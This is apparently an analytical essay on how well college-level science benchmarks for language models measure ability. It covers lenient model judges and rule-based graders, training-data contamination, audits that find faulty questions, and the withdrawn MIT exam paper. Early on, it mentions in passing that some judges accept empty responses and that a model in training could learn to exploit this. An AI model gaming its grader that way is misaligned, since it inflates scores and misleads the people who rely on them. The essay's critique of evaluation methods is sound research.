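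Model judges are generally more lenient than rule-based graders. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. However, Gupta and Joshi mention a specialised mathematics judge that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Some judges can also be fooled by a response with no content, such as a single colon. This weakness matters most in training, where a model can learn to exploit it, and much less on a benchmark that the model has not trained against.

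*Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing symbolic comparison with a model judge, because fixed rules break down when answers come in many formats. Many teams instead use a rule-based grader to accept the answers it can and a model judge to review the rest. The rules' acceptances are almost always right, but the judge still has to catch nearly all the wrong answers, so this method is less safe than it sounds.

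Suppose a model correctly solves 300 of 500 problems, and the graders have the MATH-500 error rates above. The rules alone accept 269 answers, for a score of 54%. The judge then reviews the other 231. If its error rates hold for these, it accepts about 26 correct answers and 67 wrong ones, which raises the score to 72%. The true figure is 60%, so adding this judge makes the score less accurate. A judge that compares only extracted values, and accepts about one wrong answer in a hundred, would bring the score very close to 60%. Having several judges vote helps less than it seems to, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes.

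### What scores need before anyone compares them

Grading errors change the gap between two models as well as their individual scores. Let a be the share of problems a model really solves, p the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, and q the share of correct answers it rejects. The measured score is then

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p = p + (1 − p − q)a

If p and q are the same for both models, the p at the front cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − p − q. For the MATH-500 judge this factor is 0.50, so a real gap of 20 points would appear as 10. For the rule-based grader it is 0.90, and the same gap would appear as 18. A benchmark with a lenient judge therefore needs more problems to show the same difference.

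Grading errors do more harm when their rate differs between models, because equally accurate models can then get different scores. Suppose two models each solve 80% of the problems, but one writes plain formulas and the other adds units and words. If the grader rejects 5% of the first model's correct answers and 20% of the second's, they score 76% and 64%. Qiu and colleagues saw a mild form of this on MATH-500, where a model could lose the point for including units in its answer. After simple corrections to the format, three leading models had every answer right.

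A marking rule should therefore accept any correct form of an answer, reject wrong ones, and do both equally well for every model. To check the last condition, evaluators can have experts label a sample of responses from each model and report false positives and false negatives separately, since an overall agreement rate doesn't show which kind of error is more common. They can set the tolerance for each problem according to how sensitive its answer is to its inputs, and have a person mark any answer the program cannot read instead of scoring it zero. They should also use the same grader with the same settings for every model, because a score from a 2024 paper and a score from a new run with a different grader may differ even if the two models are equally good.

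## How much of a score comes from problems seen in training?

A model may answer a benchmark problem correctly by reproducing a solution from its training data, and grading the answer doesn't show whether it did so. The presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in training data is called contamination. College-level sets are especially exposed to it because most of their problems were in print for years before anyone put them in a benchmark.

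### How textbook problems reach training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where textbook problems are easy to find. Publishers issue solution manuals, instructors post homework with worked answers on course pages, and students trade solutions on homework sites. Benchmark teams use the same sources. Chen and colleagues took the answers for five of their eleven physics textbooks from official solution manuals, and Gao and colleagues built CFE-Bench from public course pages that a web crawler could have copied.

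*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice set covering 57 subjects. The search found 13.8% of the questions together with their answers. The share was 18.1% in science, engineering and mathematics, and three out of nine in college physics. These figures are rough. Some matches may be false, because a short answer such as "4" can turn up in search results by chance, and the search would have missed reworded copies.

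Whole textbooks also become training data. For *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) used a language model to extract questions and answers from 12,800 university-level books, ending up with 728,767 questions after cleaning. They then deleted every question that a model judged to be a paraphrase of a problem in any of 13 benchmarks, including SciBench. This removed 76,927 questions, about one in ten overall and 15% of those in chemistry. The same check removed more than a quarter of the questions in Nemotron-Science, another team's science training set. The counts combine all 13 benchmarks, so they don't show how many SciBench problems had a match.

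Some developers report very little contamination. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a group of open models, puts the highest rate in any of its data sources at 0.026% of documents. But even a much lower rate could include all of a small benchmark. In a collection of a billion documents, 869 pages could hold every textbook problem in SciBench, and that is less than one document in a million. The K2-Horizon team also scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed the matches for only the 18 on which it reports results.

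Copies of benchmark questions in training data can be hard to recognise. When Nvidia's team checked training data for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it found competition problems translated into Chinese, some of which asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction. To test its detection methods, the team reworded, cropped or translated benchmark questions. Searching for shared runs of words found only about a quarter of these altered questions, so Nvidia added a language model as judge, which found 87.5% of them on one benchmark. *QCBench* (2025), a chemistry benchmark that takes some problems from the same Atkins textbook as SciBench, relies on the word search. Its audit covers only parts of three public datasets, so it cannot show what a proprietary model trained on.

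Benchmark questions can also get into training data by accident. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has no training portion, but its only file has the default label "train". According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), paraphrased GPQA questions got into the training data for the Soofi S model, in English and in machine-translated German. Outsiders who had examined the published dataset told the developers. The model's score on the hardest GPQA questions had risen from 32.3% to 43.4% during the phase of training that included the contaminated data. The score did not jump when that data was introduced, and scores on other benchmarks rose by similar amounts. The developers withdrew the model's GPQA scores.

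### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a share s of the problems has leaked, and the model solves the leaked problems at a rate m and the others at a rate a. Its score is then

(1 − s)a + sm = a + s(m − a)

so the leak adds s(m − a) to what the model would otherwise have scored.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their options and correct answers, although none of these were in its input. It reproduced in full 34.6% of the 448 questions in GPQA's main set, while the other three models reproduced none. In a programming test, it also reproduced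 a typing error from the original, "examble".

ERNIE scored 59.2% on that set, the highest of the four. When the team marked every leaked question wrong, its score dropped to 32.8%, the lowest. That is too harsh, because ERNIE would have solved some of those questions anyway. A fairer estimate compares its accuracy on the 155 leaked questions (118 correct, or 76%) with its accuracy on the other 293 (147 correct, or 50%). With s = 0.346, m = 0.76 and a = 0.50, the leak added about 9 points. Without it, ERNIE would have been about level with the models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which both scored 50.9%. This estimate assumes that the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest and that the test caught all of them.

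Benchmark problems that leak into training data can change the gap between two models' scores. Suppose one model can solve 80% of unseen problems and another can solve 30%. If both saw a fifth of the benchmark in training and solve 95% of that fifth, they score 83% and 43%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 40. If only the weaker model saw those problems, the gap is 37 points. Outsiders usually can't tell which case applies, because developers of proprietary models rarely publish their training data.

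### How well SciBench's precautions hold

To limit contamination, Wang and colleagues used problems that were hard to get as text and a closed set of exam questions. A model cannot have remembered more correct answers than it gave, so contamination could have added little to the scores of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, which never averaged above 8.4% on the textbook problems. It could have added much more to the scores of GPT-4, whose best average was 43.2%.

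The textbook problems have since become public, so newer models may well have trained on them. *Adapting While Learning* (2024) openly does so, splitting SciBench into 266 training questions and 120 test questions. Readers also can't assume that developers filter the problems out of training data. Fan and colleagues filtered them out, but SciBench is not among the 30 benchmarks in Nvidia's check. A 2026 model's high score on the textbook set is therefore weak evidence that it can solve unseen problems, unless the developer has shown that the training data didn't include the textbook problems. The closed exam set would give better evidence, but outsiders can't run new models on it.

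### Remembering an answer and learning a method

Training on textbooks is legitimate because the benchmark is supposed to reward knowledge of the subject. A model that has learned Planck's law and how to form a ratio with it can solve the Planck problem at 298 K, where the answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, and also at 310 K, where it is about 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A model that has only memorized the original question and answer can solve only the 298 K version.

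Near-copies fall between these two. Nvidia's judge sorts suspicious training texts by type, and its label "method leakage" covers problems that have the same solution method as the benchmark problem and differ only in surface details or numbers. Students routinely practise on such problems. Nvidia deletes these texts only if the judge rates the unfair advantage at 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 4.

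Chen and colleagues tried to measure what models learn from textbooks other than memorised answers, so they removed the test problems and their solutions from the books before any model studied them. The best method, GEPA, improves a model's instructions by trial and error. It raised the share of textbook problems that Qwen3-8B solved in at least one of eight attempts from 17% to 35%. But R-Zero, which used no textbook material, reached 30%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the books. On the parts of the olympiad problems, GEPA gained only about 2 points.

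### Changing the numbers or the wording

If a model has memorised an answer, changing the numbers in the problem should expose it. In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) generated three variants of each of 100 physics problems, using different values. All fifteen models they compared scored lower on the variants, by 22.5 points on average. OpenAI's o3 fell from 79% to 51%. The team interprets this as a sign that models rely on memorisation.

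The marking rule would lower scores even for a model that had memorised nothing, because a model earns credit for a problem only if it gets every variant right. If o3 solved each variant independently with a probability of 0.79, it would get all three right 0.79³ = 49% of the time, close to the 51% it scored. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to find the same problems hard each time, so the rule alone would cause a smaller fall than this. We can't tell from the published scores how much of the fall is due to memorisation. Average accuracy over the variants would be a fairer comparison. The original problems were also an imperfect sample of what models might have memorised, because reviewers had already reworded them.

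In *EngiBench*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers and context in engineering problems, many from existing benchmarks, and tested 16 models. Accuracy on one-step problems hardly changed. On problems with several steps, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 9.3 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 8.3 for Mixtral-8x7B, but only 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Memorised answers could explain why the small models lost points, but unreliable skill explains it at least as well. When Zhou and colleagues added the relevant formulas and definitions to the problems, Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.6 points, so it had often lacked knowledge that the problems required. A small loss doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that has memorised a full worked solution can put the new numbers into the old steps and still get the right answer.

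### Closed exams, new problems and publication dates

Another approach is to use problems that could not have been in the training data. GPT-4 did better on SciBench's closed exams than on its textbook problems. Wang and colleagues give GPT-4's exam average as 57.5% in one place and 51.6% as the best exam score in another, against 33.8% on the textbook set without examples. Contamination would tend to raise the textbook score instead. But the exams cover different subjects, and the team graded them by the instructors' rubrics, so the scores are hardly comparable.

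*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares gains instead of scores. Its team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic physics problems, then tested it on problems adapted from public sources and on TPBench, a private set written by physicists. The public problems could have leaked through the original model's training text or through the stronger model that wrote the synthetic problems. Average accuracy over five attempts rose by 5.6 and 5.9 points on the two public sets and by 5.7 on the private one. These similar gains are good evidence that the extra training did not pass on memorised answers. They reveal little about whether the original model had already seen the public problems, because any answers it remembered would raise its scores both before and after the training and cancel out of the gain.

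Newly written problems that imitate an old set test the original model more directly. Zhou and colleagues cite GSM1k, a set of grade-school problems in the style of GSM8K, on which accuracy was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. An unusual drop at that date would suggest that memory raised the scores on older problems, though the later problems may be harder. This method suits annual competitions better than textbooks, because competitions set new problems each year. Textbook exercises often pass from one edition to the next with few changes, so a book's publication date doesn't show when its problems first appeared.

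### Old and new truss problems

The cleanest recent comparison of published and unpublished college problems comes from statics, the study of forces on structures at rest. A truss is a framework of straight bars joined at their ends, like the side of a railway bridge. A typical problem asks for the force in one bar. For *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) collected 98 truss problems from six textbooks and wrote 102 of their own. They solved every problem with two independent programs and had a person check each one.

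Thirteen models attempted each problem once, given its text and a drawing. Ten scored higher on the textbook problems, and the median gap across all thirteen was 1.8 points. Among the three open-weight models, the gap was 9.0 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and 8.6 for both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Claude Opus 5 scored 5.3 points higher on the new problems.

Gaps of this size can arise by chance. For a model that solves 75% of the problems, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of a chance difference) is

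√(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/98 + 1/102)) ≈ 0.061

or about 6 points. The largest gap is only one and a half standard errors. The error is smaller for a model as accurate as Claude Opus 5, about 4 points, but its gap is also well within two standard errors.

The thirteen results are far from thirteen separate pieces of evidence, because every model was tested on the same 200 problems. If the new problems happened to be harder, most models would do worse on them. That could explain why ten of the thirteen models did worse, and why the three open-weight models had similar gaps.

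There is good reason to think the two groups differ in difficulty, because they contain different kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Textbook | New |
|---|---|---|
| Forces found joint by joint | 47 | 37 |
| Forces found by cutting the truss in two | 39 | 20 |
| Bars that carry no force | 8 | 23 |
| Unknown load or dimension | 4 | 22 |

The last two kinds make up 12% of the textbook problems but 44% of the new ones. Apostolakis and colleagues' example of a hard task, which only seven of the thirteen models solved, is of the third kind. The drawings differ too, since 25 of the new ones are handwritten and the other 77 come in 30 styles. Differences in difficulty can easily change a score by more than a few points. On SciBench, for example, GPT-4-Turbo scored 57% on one physical chemistry textbook by Atkins and his co-authors and 27% on another.

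Memory of published problems cannot account for the strongest models' scores on the new problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 194 of the 200 problems, so even if it got all 98 textbook problems right, it must have solved at least 96 of the 102 new ones, or 94%.

A second test produced a larger gap. The team showed each model a correct solution and a student's message insisting it was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol stood by the correct solution 19.1 points less often on the new problems than on the textbook ones, a gap of more than three standard errors. Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that models may defend solutions to familiar problems more firmly, but they did not test for familiarity, and the difference in problem types also affects this result.

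Their software could separate the two explanations because each problem is a template whose numbers can vary within a set range. Comparing scores on the textbook problems with default and new numbers would keep the kind of problem and the style of drawing the same. The team used only the default values, partly because one full run of all the tests cost about $2,000.

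## How many of the questions are faulty, and what does that do to the scores?

Contamination tends to raise a model's score, but faulty questions tend to lower it, because a model that answers one correctly can still lose the point. A question is faulty if its reference answer is wrong, or if its wording is too ambiguous or incomplete to allow a single answer. The fullest count of these errors in physics comes from an audit that a Yale-led team (Ansari and colleagues) published in September 2026. About 40 faculty members and graduate researchers checked questions from six benchmarks. They found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had seldom made a physics mistake when a grader marked its answer wrong.

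### How the audit worked

Three of the six benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, draw on existing exercises and exams. Specialists wrote the questions for the other three, which are harder than most college problems. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions across many subjects. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, and CritPt has 70 challenges from current areas of physics research.

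The auditors gave each case one of three labels. A model error means the question and reference are sound but the model's answer is wrong. A grader error means all three are sound but the grader rejected the model's answer. A benchmark error means the question or reference is defective, whatever the model answered.

The team first ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four of the benchmarks, allowing up to five attempts per question in PHYBench and HLE-Physics and one in the other two. The graders accepted an answer to 252 of the questions, and the team sent the other 250 to physics PhD students for review. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists reviewed questions regardless of how the model had done.

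| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 that the model missed, of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 that the model missed, of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 that the model missed, of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 that the model missed, of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
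| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| Total | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Of the 308 cases with an error, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% were grader errors and 6% were model errors. The benchmark errors include 51 faulty questions in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark that specialists found by reading them, whether or not the model had lost a point on them. Among the 250 rejected answers alone, 143 were benchmark errors, 95 were grader errors and 12 (about 5%) were model errors.

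Of the 95 grader errors, 88 (including the rejected formula for the tension in a rope) come from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based graders. UGPhysics, which adds a language model as judge, had only three. However, the team had replaced the benchmark's original judge, an older OpenAI model, with a current one, so the published version may reject more correct answers.

### What the faults look like

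One faulty question in UGPhysics is about a standard topic in first-year mechanics. A particle moves under a spring force −kx and a friction force −rẋ, and r₀ is the critical friction, at which it just stops oscillating. The question asks whether, for some starting conditions, weaker friction could return the particle to its equilibrium position sooner. The reference answer is no. But a particle released from rest at distance x₀ with critical friction is at

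x(t) = x₀(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt), where ω = √(k/m)

which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. With weaker friction the particle oscillates, so it passes through equilibrium after a finite time, and the answer is yes. Critical friction is the quickest way to settle without overshooting, which is probably what the question's author had in mind.

A reference answer can also be wrong because of an arithmetic error. An HLE-Physics question about the angles between four stars, seen by two observers in relative motion, asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The reference answer is −√2, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The auditor found that the derivation was correct until its last line, which should have given 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

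Other questions leave out something the solver needs. One in PRISM-Physics asks for an electron's time of flight and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distance or speed. The omission can be subtler in advanced problems. A CritPt challenge asks for the lowest energy of a grid of interacting spins and sets the strength of each interaction to 1, but doesn't specify whether the interactions are written with Pauli matrices or with spin operators, which are half as large. Physicists use both conventions. Each interaction multiplies two of these matrices or operators, so the energies differ by a factor of four. The specialist repaired the challenge by writing out the formula for the energy.

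### Scores before and after correction

The team removed the faulty questions from the first four benchmarks. In the other two, specialists repaired 48 of the 51 faulty questions and removed the other three. The models then answered the remaining questions again, and a language model judged every answer by the same procedure, adapted from Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives mean@4, the average accuracy over four attempts, in per cent. The CritPt scores before correction, however, average five attempts and come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Claude Fable 5 is Anthropic's model and Gemini 3.1 Pro is Google's.

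| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 | 20.0 → 2.6 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 | 5.5 → 9.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 | 8.3 → 4.3 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 | 6.3 → 13.8 |
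| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 | 10.5 → 9.2 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 | 14.6 → 32.9 |

Every score rose after correction, but some gaps between models narrowed and others widened. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini grew from about 15 points to 33.

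The difference is whether the errors cut every model's score in the same proportion. On PHYBench they did not. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score was 29% of its corrected one, Claude Fable 5's was 45% and Gemini's was 52%. All three models solve nearly nine in ten of the sound questions, so the gaps in their original scores came from the marking. The rule-based grader could probably parse some models' formulas better than others'.

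On CritPt, the models' original scores were 37%, 37% and 32% of their corrected scores. Lowering every model's score by a similar proportion shrinks the gaps between models, as grader errors do when they occur at the same rate for every model. The pattern is the same on HLE-Physics, where original scores were 60% to 63% of corrected scores and the gap between models doubled after correction.

A faulty benchmark can create false differences between models or hide real ones, and readers can't tell which has happened from the scores alone. UGPhysics, the set closest to SciBench in its sources and level, changed least. The three models tested on it already scored 78% to 87% before correction.

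### How far to trust the corrected scores

The selection of questions favours GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first four benchmarks, the auditors saw only questions that this model had missed. Faulty questions that it passed are therefore still in the corrected set, where they can lower the other models' scores, while faulty questions that it missed and another model passed were removed. UGPhysics had several of these. A model that failed all 18 faulty UGPhysics questions could score at most 82%, but Gemini averaged 86.5% before correction, so it must have matched the recorded answer on the equivalent of at least 4.5 of them. It may have guessed, since questions like the one about friction have only two possible answers. Removing the faulty questions turned Gemini's lead of 3.5 points over GPT-5.6 Sol into a deficit of 1.2.

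Before HLE-Physics was corrected, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score was equivalent to 95.5 correct answers out of 202, and Gemini's to 82.8. On the 116 questions left after the 86 faulty ones were removed, their scores were equivalent to 91.2 and 75.2. Gemini's total therefore fell by about three more than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which accounts for roughly 3 of the 7.5 percentage points by which the gap between them grew.

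The removed questions might also have been harder than the rest. When a question is defective and the model's answer is also wrong, the audit records only the defect, so it doesn't show how many of the 86 removed questions GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed even without the defects. If it would have failed them all, its accuracy on the full set would be about 45%, and if it would have solved them all, about 88%. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often solved a problem correctly when the reference was wrong, which is evidence against the lower figure. The corrected accuracy of 78.7% still covers only the questions that remained.

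CMT-Benchmark avoids most of this. Its specialists read all 50 questions and kept 49, and the same judge marked the answers before and after the repairs, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 61.0% to 87.2% reflects the repairs. But a repair can make a question easier even if it only adds an assumption, because choosing the right assumption is part of solving a physics problem.

The doubt is larger for CritPt, whose official answers are secret. The auditors worked out their own answers, with one specialist for each challenge. Before they had repaired any question, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges under their procedure, against 32.3% on all 70 in Artificial Analysis's test. The 14 missing challenges can explain only a small part of this gap. Even if the model had failed all of them, 32.3% of 70 is 22.6 challenges, or 40% of the 56. Most of the difference must come from the reference answers,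 the judging or the test conditions, and outsiders cannot check the official answers to find out which.

The specialists could use AI tools if they verified the results themselves, so the new references could share a model's mistakes, as with the corrected doctoral exam set. A separate audit is consistent with the Yale one. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the CritPt problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in high scores, and it used its own experts and judge.

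The models also ran under different conditions on CritPt, so the 33-point gap there isn't purely a difference between models. On the three specialist benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 ran inside their developers' coding agents and had tools, while Gemini had none. On CritPt, the first two also ran at Max reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem, while Gemini ran at High. A model that can run a program to check its algebra has an advantage that has little to do with knowing more physics. The PHYBench comparison is cleaner because no model had tools there.

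The public-source results come from small samples. Each sample began with 100 questions, and the score of a model that solves 90% of 87 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. The final gaps on PHYBench and UGPhysics are too small to rank the models. The PHYBench sample also isn't random. It consists of the 100 questions whose answers are public, and models may have trained on them.

The labelling is another weakness. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 rejected answers and agreed on 140, or 71%. A third reviewer settled the other 56. Most of these disagreements (34) were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, which matters little for judging the model. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. Even if all 22 were model errors, adding them to the 12 confirmed ones would give 34 out of 250, or 14%, so these disputes don't overturn the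 main finding. The finding is less secure against a bias shared by all the reviewers, since each had an AI-written preliminary review on screen while deciding.

Nobody checked the 252 answers that the graders had accepted, so the audit could find points the models had wrongly lost but not points they had wrongly gained. The common judge in the corrected tests can also accept wrong answers, as the studies of model judges found.

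Removing faulty questions makes the remaining mistakes easier to study. GPT-5.6 Sol got fewer than two of four attempts accepted on 45 of the corrected questions. In one HLE-Physics problem, all four attempts correctly found the three symmetry factors of a set of diagrams, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors, giving about 0.09 instead of 192. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) had made a similar point about easier tests in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimise errors and ambiguity, and found that leading models still failed some elementary word problems. Wrong labels had hidden these failures, because readers who know that a benchmark has errors can easily blame those errors for every wrong answer.

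### Other benchmarks after correction

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Experts and models together passed 668 as sound. The team repaired 1,143 and set aside the other 689 because they could not settle whether those were valid. Some repairs changed only the worked explanation, so they don't affect scores.

Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14.4% to 52.5% on those questions and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full set of text questions. The ratio of these two gains suggests that about a quarter of the text questions had a defect that affected the score. That is close to an earlier estimate by FutureHouse, a research organisation, that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

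The corrections raised the scores of weaker models about as much as those of stronger ones. The ranking stayed the same, and the gap between the best model (Gemini 3 Pro) and the worst (Grok 4.1) shrank from 20 points to 19. The team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained 8 points, no more than its competitors did.

Physics was among the hardest subjects to settle. Among the questions that failed the first check, Zhai's experts judged only 30% of the physics problem statements valid and marked most of the rest uncertain. This supports the Yale finding that many HLE-Physics questions are poorly specified. It also suggests caution about the Yale labels, because PhD students assigned a definite cause to every case they reviewed, while Zhai's experts often couldn't decide.

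The best evidence of gaps reappearing comes from SciCode, a set of research-level science problems that models solve by writing code. Hu, Deng and colleagues (*SciCode-Verified*, 2026) had experts check all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused correct solutions to fail. A typical defect involves a method for splitting a matrix into two factors, Q and R. Flipping the sign of the last column of Q and of the last diagonal entry of R leaves their product unchanged, so both versions are correct. The problem didn't specify a sign, but the test accepted only one.

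SciCode counts a problem as solved only if every part passes, so one faulty part can make a model fail the whole problem. Defects that cause correct solutions to fail affect 54% of the parts but 91% of the problems. Hu and colleagues tested twelve models on the original and corrected versions of the same 64 problems, leaving out one that could not be corrected. The models solved between 9% and 27% of the original problems and between 69% and 92% of the corrected ones. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, an open-weight model, grew from two problems to eight. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth.

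The team kept the rest of the test the same, so these changes can be attributed to the corrections more clearly than those in the Yale audit. They are still uncertain because most of the scores come from a single run. The eight-problem gap for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek is about two standard errors. Seed had been first by only one problem, which is too little to mean much.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Ong et al., 2024), 14 experts re-checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample, and estimated a rate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark after adjusting for subject size. The rate was 57% in virology and more than 20% in college chemistry. Some chemistry questions were faulty because they ran over several lines in the original exam, and the conversion program turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D.

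Gema and colleagues report large changes in rank after removing the faulty questions, but these are weak evidence. In their comparison, GPT-4's score on human sexuality falls from 91% to 43%. Removing questions could do that only if more than four-fifths of them were faulty, so the two scores probably come from different set-ups, or one is a mistake. In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. This may be a sign of contamination, since a model that often gives the same wrong answer as the answer key may have seen the key in training.

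### The MIT exam paper of 2023

Unsolvable questions once helped to expose an inflated result. In June 2023, in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,550 questions from 30 MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science, and reported that GPT-4 solved all 288 test questions. Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, examined the data soon after the paper appeared and, according to Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT 4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023), found ten questions that nobody could solve. If all ten were in the test set, a model marked fairly could have scored at most 278 out of 288.

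This result came from the procedure. GPT-4 answered each question without examples, then graded its answer against the recorded solution from 0 to 5. Any question with less than full marks went on to another round with a different prompt, for at least five rounds. This gives a lenient grader repeated chances to accept a wrong answer. If GPT-4 accepted a third of wrong answers, independently in each round, about 87% of the questions it answered wrongly every time would still pass within five rounds.

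Some of the prompts also effectively gave away the answer. The second round gave GPT-4 the three most similar questions in the collection, with their solutions. The collection counted each part of a question as a separate question, so the most similar one could be a near-copy. When Chowdhuri and colleagues reran the round without examples, about 58% of the first 96 answers they graded were correct and 32% were wrong, with the rest invalid or mostly correct. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives their figure as 62.5%, compared with the 90% that the original paper had reported.

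On 24 June, three MIT professors who co-wrote the paper said that its senior author, Iddo Drori, had posted it without the consent of many of the other co-authors and despite knowing of problems that needed correcting. According to a *Chronicle of Higher Education* report summarised in iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* (2023), he had also assured one of them that the course instructors had given permission to use their material, which they had not. The reason given for withdrawing the paper that day was the lack of permission to release the data, and the faulty questions and the marking were not mentioned.

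## What does a score on these problems measure?

Even on sound problems that no model has seen, a score combines several abilities into one number. To solve the Planck problem, a model has to know the law, set up the ratio, and do the algebra and arithmetic. If a problem includes a drawing, the model also has to read it. It gets the point only if it does every step correctly. Suppose a model recalls the right law 90% of the time, sets the problem up correctly 90% of the time and gets the arithmetic right half the time, and that these are independent. It scores about 40%. A model with perfect arithmetic that gets each of the other two steps right 64% of the time scores about the same.

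One way to separate these abilities is to remove one from the test, as SciBench's Python setting does with arithmetic. With the same number of solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 30.4% when it did the arithmetic itself and 43.2% when it wrote code to do it, so arithmetic errors accounted for at least a good part of the 13-point difference. But the Python setting also tests the ability to write code. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 39.5% to 28.5% under the same change, and Claude 2's score barely changed. When Wang and colleagues replaced Python with the Wolfram Language, Claude 2 scored 6.7 points lower than with plain chain-of-thought prompting, perhaps because it made syntax errors.

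The ability to read figures is harder to isolate. On SciBench's figure problems, GPT-4's best score was 13.8%, against 43.2% on text problems. But instead of the images, GPT-4 received captions from Google's Bard chatbot and whatever text a separate program could extract. Its score therefore depended partly on Bard, and a caption that left out a length could make a problem unsolvable. In CFE-Bench, the model receives the images themselves, and Gemini 3 Flash's score dropped less, from 58.7% on text problems to 48.6% on those with figures. Some of that drop may come from the subjects, since the figure problems include more engineering.

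### Sorting the errors by cause

Another approach is to read the wrong solutions and identify the error in each. For SciBench, two college students read GPT-3.5's failed attempts at problems with worked solutions and marked the line where each attempt went wrong and why. The team then condensed 112 of these notes into ten skills with GPT-4's help. Some of the skills are fairly distinct (calculation, spatial perception, turning steps into code, knowing the science), but others overlap. It is hard to separate "logical reasoning" from "problem deduction" or "causal reasoning", for example.

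For each wrong solution, GPT-3.5 then picked the missing skill from the list, and people checked the labels and threw out about 20% of them. This takes little effort, but GPT-3.5 itself got about nine in ten of these problems wrong. The table gives the labels whose shares changed most when GPT-3.5 solved the problems with chain-of-thought prompting rather than without it. Neither prompt included examples.

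| Missing skill | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 29.0% | 13.6% |
| Causal reasoning | 18.3% | 32.2% |
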